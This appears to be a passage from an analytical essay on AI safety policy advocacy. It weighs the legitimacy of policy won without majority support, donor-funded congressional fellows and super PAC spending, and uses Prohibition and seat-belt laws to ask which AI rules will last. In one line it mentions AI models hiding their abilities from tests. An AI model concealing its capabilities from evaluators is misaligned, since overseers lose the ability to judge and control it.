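The defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence for joining a broad coalition. Leicht accepts the example but thinks it applies only to blocking a bill, and the same coalition's failure to agree on a federal law supports his view. A safety group could therefore join a coalition to defend state laws while keeping its own proposal for frontier models separate, though this might disappoint allies who expected help in return.

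### Matching the strategy to the missing support

When most people oppose a measure, a mass movement mostly draws attention to how unpopular it is. Advocates have a better chance with officials who can act without a popular vote, especially if the measure serves a purpose those officials already accept. Whittlestone's approach fits this case best. A movement makes sense only if its organisers have years to change people's minds.

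If voters have no settled view, direct briefings are most useful, and a loud campaign might push the parties into opposite positions before either has thought about the subject. ControlAI's openness helps here because a legislator who knows the real reason for a bill can defend it against opponents. Leicht's case for quiet expertise is also strongest in this situation.

When people favour a measure but give it little weight, another briefing may only tell a legislator what she already believes and can safely ignore. Public pressure can change that, and everyday concerns such as jobs and children will probably create more of it than fear of extinction. Leicht's warning about drift applies most here, because the issue that attracts attention may replace the one advocates care about.

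When a leader refuses a popular measure, as Trump has refused general AI rules, advocates can make refusal more politically damaging or turn to state governments. Meanwhile, they can ask him for the parts of their programme that he has his own reasons to support. A president who constantly talks about beating China may well agree to protect American models from theft, even if briefings on extinction would never persuade him.

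## Whether policy won without a majority is legitimate and lasts

Advocates who plan to win a policy without majority support assume that doing so is legitimate. Critics reply that a law binds everyone, so a few people with money shouldn't be able to obtain one that most citizens wouldn't have chosen. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) raises this objection against AI companies, their executives and their investors, who gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms. The centre wants stricter limits on political money, and it counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's leaders. By its reasoning, a donor who favours regulation drowns out ordinary voters just as much as one who opposes it.

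Voters are even worse off if they can't tell what the money is for. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned ads about subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI. Someone who votes for a candidate because of such an ad helps decide AI policy without hearing about it. On the safety side, some of the money comes from people the winner would not represent. Four months before Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan, three quarters of his donations had come from outside the state, largely from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

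The objection applies to some policies more than others. Most Americans want independent safety standards, so a donor who helps get them adopted isn't imposing anything on the majority. Still, a majority that needs a donor's help has little power of its own. Full preemption lacks majority support, and a pause has it only under some wordings of the poll question. People who would enact either one anyway need a justification beyond public support.

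### May representatives use their own judgement?

The classic justification for policy without majority support comes from Edmund Burke, who won a seat in Parliament for Bristol in 1774. He told his voters that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He argued that Parliament existed to deliberate, and that deliberation is pointless if people who haven't heard the debate have already decided the result. Burke later supported freer trade for Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol. In 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election because he was going to lose, and took a seat that his patron controlled.

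In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that Burke's view and the opposing view, that representatives must follow instructions, are each partly right. For Pitkin, representatives must use their own judgement to act in people's interest while staying responsive to their wishes. They may go against those wishes, but not persistently, and they must explain why the wishes conflict with people's interests. She saw more room for independent judgement on questions that expertise can answer than on questions about what people value.

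AI bills usually raise both technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a model that hides its abilities, and questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical progress. A computer scientist's answer to a question of value deserves no extra weight.

Industry lobbyists can use Burke's argument too, because it defends a governor who vetoes a popular bill as well as one who signs an unpopular one. Pitkin's demand for an explanation is more useful for telling good decisions from bad ones. Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, so voters could judge them. The MPs who abolished hanging against majority opinion did so in recorded votes. But nobody has publicly explained who cut the audits from SB 53, so voters have no one to hold responsible.

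Even a public explanation does little good if voters never hear it. A representative's freedom to disagree with voters is easier to defend when they can remove her for it, but they rarely will over an issue they pay little attention to. Burke's argument that representatives should use their own judgment also doesn't excuse an official who has listened to only one side.

### People with no vote and people with little information

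An AI catastrophe would also harm children, foreigners and people not yet born, none of whom can vote in an American election. If future people count, today's voters may be a small minority of those with something at stake. This is a strong argument for preventing extinction even without majority support, since later voters can repeal an unnecessary safety law but can't undo an extinction. It is harder for developers to make the same argument on behalf of future patients who need medicines AI might discover, because a delay of a few years would mostly harm people who are alive now.

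Nobody elected safety advocates to speak for the unborn, who can't object if the advocates get their interests wrong. Someone could defend almost any policy by claiming to speak for future people. In Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner can make recommendations to public bodies, which must follow them or publish a good reason for refusing. This makes public bodies consider future people's interests without letting self-appointed representatives overrule living voters.

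Advocates also say they can't be defying public opinion if the public hasn't formed one. This fits SB 1047, where support depended heavily on which description people had just read. But a lobbyist can also say that the 86% who want safety standards haven't formed an opinion, and each side tends to call the public well informed when the public agrees with it.

Advocates who say the public is uninformed, but would rather not inform it, are exploiting that lack of information. To use the argument fairly, they would include a test that they might fail. Organisers could give randomly chosen citizens the best case from both sides and time to question experts, then ask what they think. Ireland convened a citizens' assembly on abortion before its 2018 referendum, and the voters ended up agreeing with the assembly.

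### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In October 2023, Politico published the best-known charge against AI safety groups, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that the funder had effectively created. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

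The law allows non-profits to pay the fellows' salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on the company's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

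Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

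Outside money for congressional staff is not unusual. TechCongress, another non-profit, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, following the model of a foundation that sends medical professionals there. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that as a congressional aide he was "increasingly underwater" on technology and struggled to find experts. Zwetsloot hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress could make them unnecessary by hiring more experts itself, but it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Until it hires more, offices that turn fellows away may depend more on company lobbyists.

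Bordelon shows that the fellows had access, but doesn't identify a law that they changed. The evidence of influence is better for RAND, which helped with Biden's 2023 order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress six weeks before. Other parts of the letter are less reliable. Cruz presented the order as part of a censorship campaign, and he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which had links to the foundation but didn't own it.

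#### Would the rules help the companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would help smaller ones. Who is right depends largely on which companies the law exempts. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million, so a law that covered both would favour the larger company. If the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million, as SB 53 does for most duties, the same $5 million is at most 1% of a covered company's revenue.

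The leading companies disagreed about licensing. A month after Altman endorsed it in the Senate, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it looked like "picking winners".

#### What has changed since 2023

The sums are much larger now, and more of the money comes from an AI company and its staff. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows, while Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action. Anthropic employees had also given more than $880,000 directly to candidates by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic replied that its staff donate as private citizens. That is true, but a legislator who receives several of these donations will notice where the donors work.

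Skaggs's complaint about disclosure is also harder to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the network Anthropic supports has received millions more from donors whose names are not public. It is hard for a group to justify hiding who pays for its campaigns while it asks AI companies to be open about their risks.

The critics have also changed. In 2023 many were academics who wanted Congress to deal first with bias, misinformation and other present harms. By September 2026 the loudest were Trump officials who opposed regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes attacks by the Pentagon's leaders on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members working on AI risk. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing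 AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published the same month, repeats the charge that groups warning about AI have undeclared loyalties.

These attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Donors can't have created most of that concern by funding a few dozen congressional aides. The funding has more influence on the details of bills, which voters don't follow and a well-placed adviser can change.

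### Why some reforms last

A law's opponents usually remain after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied which American reforms survived after enactment. In a 2021 interview for the Niskanen Center, he said that a reform is more likely to last if it creates groups with a stake in keeping it, leads people or companies to make investments that are costly to reverse, and divides or weakens its opponents. He also found that lasting reforms often replace the institutions that ran the old policy.

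Airline deregulation is one of his examples. After Congress passed it in 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes around large hubs and new carriers entered the market. Congress then closed the agency that had set fares. A later Congress that wanted to restore the old system would have had to recreate the agency and break up route networks that had cost billions.

Under the 1988 Medicare reform, older people had to start paying premiums at once for benefits that would come later, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the following year.

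Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that federal programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. He cited research that found a 4–5% chance each year in that period that a programme would change substantially or end. At a steady rate, 34–40% would do so within the decade. The risk of termination is about 1% a year, so supporters have more reason to worry about a law surviving without its most important parts. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is still in force, but Congress has removed several provisions that its designers expected to control costs.

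He doesn't think polls taken when a law passes reliably show whether it will last, because the public often has no well-grounded opinion until it has experienced the effects. Organised groups matter more to the law's survival. Party support matters too, since a law passed by one party alone is more vulnerable to repeal than one passed with the same number of votes from both. A measure that does its work quickly, such as the 2008 bank rescue, depends less on organised groups and party support.

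### Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, showed that a minority can win a constitutional amendment, the most durable kind of law, and still lose it. The League organised through Protestant churches and campaigned on a single issue. It supported candidates from either party, even those who drank, as long as they voted against alcohol.

Suppose 45% of a district always votes Republican, 45% always votes Democratic, and 10% votes for whichever candidate supports Prohibition. If only one candidate supports it, he wins by 55 to 45, although nine in ten voters chose for other reasons. If both support it, nobody on the ballot opposes Prohibition. Politicians elsewhere noticed when Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, lost in 1905 after weakening a bill the Anti-Saloon League wanted, while other Republicans on the state ticket won.

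The income tax, introduced in 1913, also helped the campaign for Prohibition by making the federal government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and the First World War helped by making German-American brewers unpopular. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, the states had ratified it by January 1919, and Prohibition began a year later.

No national opinion polls existed, so no one can be sure that most Americans opposed national Prohibition. More than half the states had already adopted some form of prohibition. Ohio voted for a state ban in 1918 and a year later rejected the national amendment by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court held that the rejection didn't count, because the Constitution left ratification to legislatures. Many people had expected the ban to spare beer and wine, but Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which banned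 both.

The Eighteenth Amendment was weak by Patashnik's criteria. Its benefits, such as fewer deaths from liver disease, were spread across families who had no reason to organise. The people who invested most in the new system were smugglers, who could not easily lobby for it in public. Congress never paid for serious enforcement, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923.

The industrialist Pierre du Pont and other men richer than the brewers funded a campaign to repeal Prohibition, partly because they hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace taxes on income. Taxing alcohol became more attractive when the Depression cut government revenue. Their small, funded coalition helped end Prohibition, but this time most voters agreed with it.

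In February 1933 Congress sent an amendment repealing Prohibition to specially elected state conventions, bypassing legislatures in which rural, dry districts were overrepresented. Nearly three quarters of the votes cast for delegates were for repeal, which took effect that December. The constitutional ban had lasted less than fourteen years. The Anti-Saloon League had successfully pressured politicians who feared its voters, but it had done little to persuade the people who would have to obey the law.

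### Laws that people came to accept

Some laws that most people oppose at first gain acceptance later. Britain abolished the death penalty while most people still supported it, and support fell below half only decades later. When New York passed the first American seat-belt law in 1984, most drivers didn't wear belts and polls showed that most people opposed a legal requirement. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's law in 1986 but kept the one the legislature passed in 1994. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear a belt.

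Carmakers lobbied for state seat belt laws after the federal government told them in 1984 that they could avoid having to install airbags or automatic belts if enough states required people to buckle up. Too few states qualified in the end, but by then many had belt laws.

Fewer than four in ten Stockholm residents supported a charge for driving into the city before a trial of it began in January 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Support later rose to around 70%.

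Drivers in Stockholm could see emptier roads, and buckling a seat belt turned out to be a small nuisance. Prohibition took away something people enjoyed every week, while its benefits were hard to notice. AI safety rules are closer to seat belt laws in how little they inconvenience ordinary people, but their benefits are even harder to notice than Prohibition's. If a test stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, voters never see the harm it prevented, so they have no reason to credit the law. Patashnik makes a similar point about public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Advocates therefore can't count on support growing as people live under the rules, unless incident reports show the public what the rules prevented.

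### Which AI measures have defenders

Patashnik sees a warning sign that a policy may not last when its benefits are spread widely and its losses come early and fall on a few. Most rules for frontier developers fit this pattern, but some measures have begun to create groups that would want to keep them.

| Measure | Who would have a reason to defend it | Who could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois audit law | Audit firms with yearly contracts | State legislature and governor, Congress or the courts |
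| California's SB 53 | Whistleblowers, and researchers who use the published plans | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | Staff of the new oversight office, once it is running | The same |
| British AI Security Institute | Its staff and the ministries that rely on its tests | Ministers |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Security agencies that see new models early | Any president |
| White House accord | Auditors that the signatories hire | Any signatory, by leaving |
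| Super Intelligence Force | Its members, mainly | The president |

Of the state laws, the Illinois law looks the best protected against repeal. Once audit firms have hired specialists and developers have built systems to pass the audits, repeal would waste money both have spent. But auditors might defend an easy audit as readily as a strict one. SB 53 has fewer committed defenders, but it costs companies so little that they may not bother to attack it separately from other state laws.

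Leicht argued in 2024 that advocates should have used the first policy window to build institutions before pushing for binding rules, because a testing institute attracts less opposition and gains credibility over time. The British and American institutes support his argument, since both have outlasted the governments that founded them.

The accord and the Super Intelligence Force depend most on one office-holder, Trump. His June order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, but the National Security Agency has a role in the reviews, and intelligence agencies rarely give up access to information voluntarily. That gives a future president a reason to keep the reviews, even one who dislikes the rest of Trump's AI policy.

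Congress has barely begun to build its own institutions. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly after incidents. A permanent committee on AI would give some legislators a career interest in the subject. But Democrats who are about to chair existing committees have lobbied against even a temporary panel, because it would take work away from them.

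A federal statute would be the hardest measure to undo. It would probably need Republican votes to pass the Senate, which would make later repeal less likely, and opponents would normally need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. For now the binding rules are state laws, which are still early in the decade when they are most at risk, and New York's has not yet taken effect. If the risk that a law is substantially changed or ended is 4–5% a year, the risk over five years is 18–23%. Those five years matter most to people who expect dangerous AI soon. The annual rates come from federal programmes, many of which pay people who will fight to keep them. A state law that only imposes costs on companies, and that the White House wants Congress to override, is probably at greater risk.
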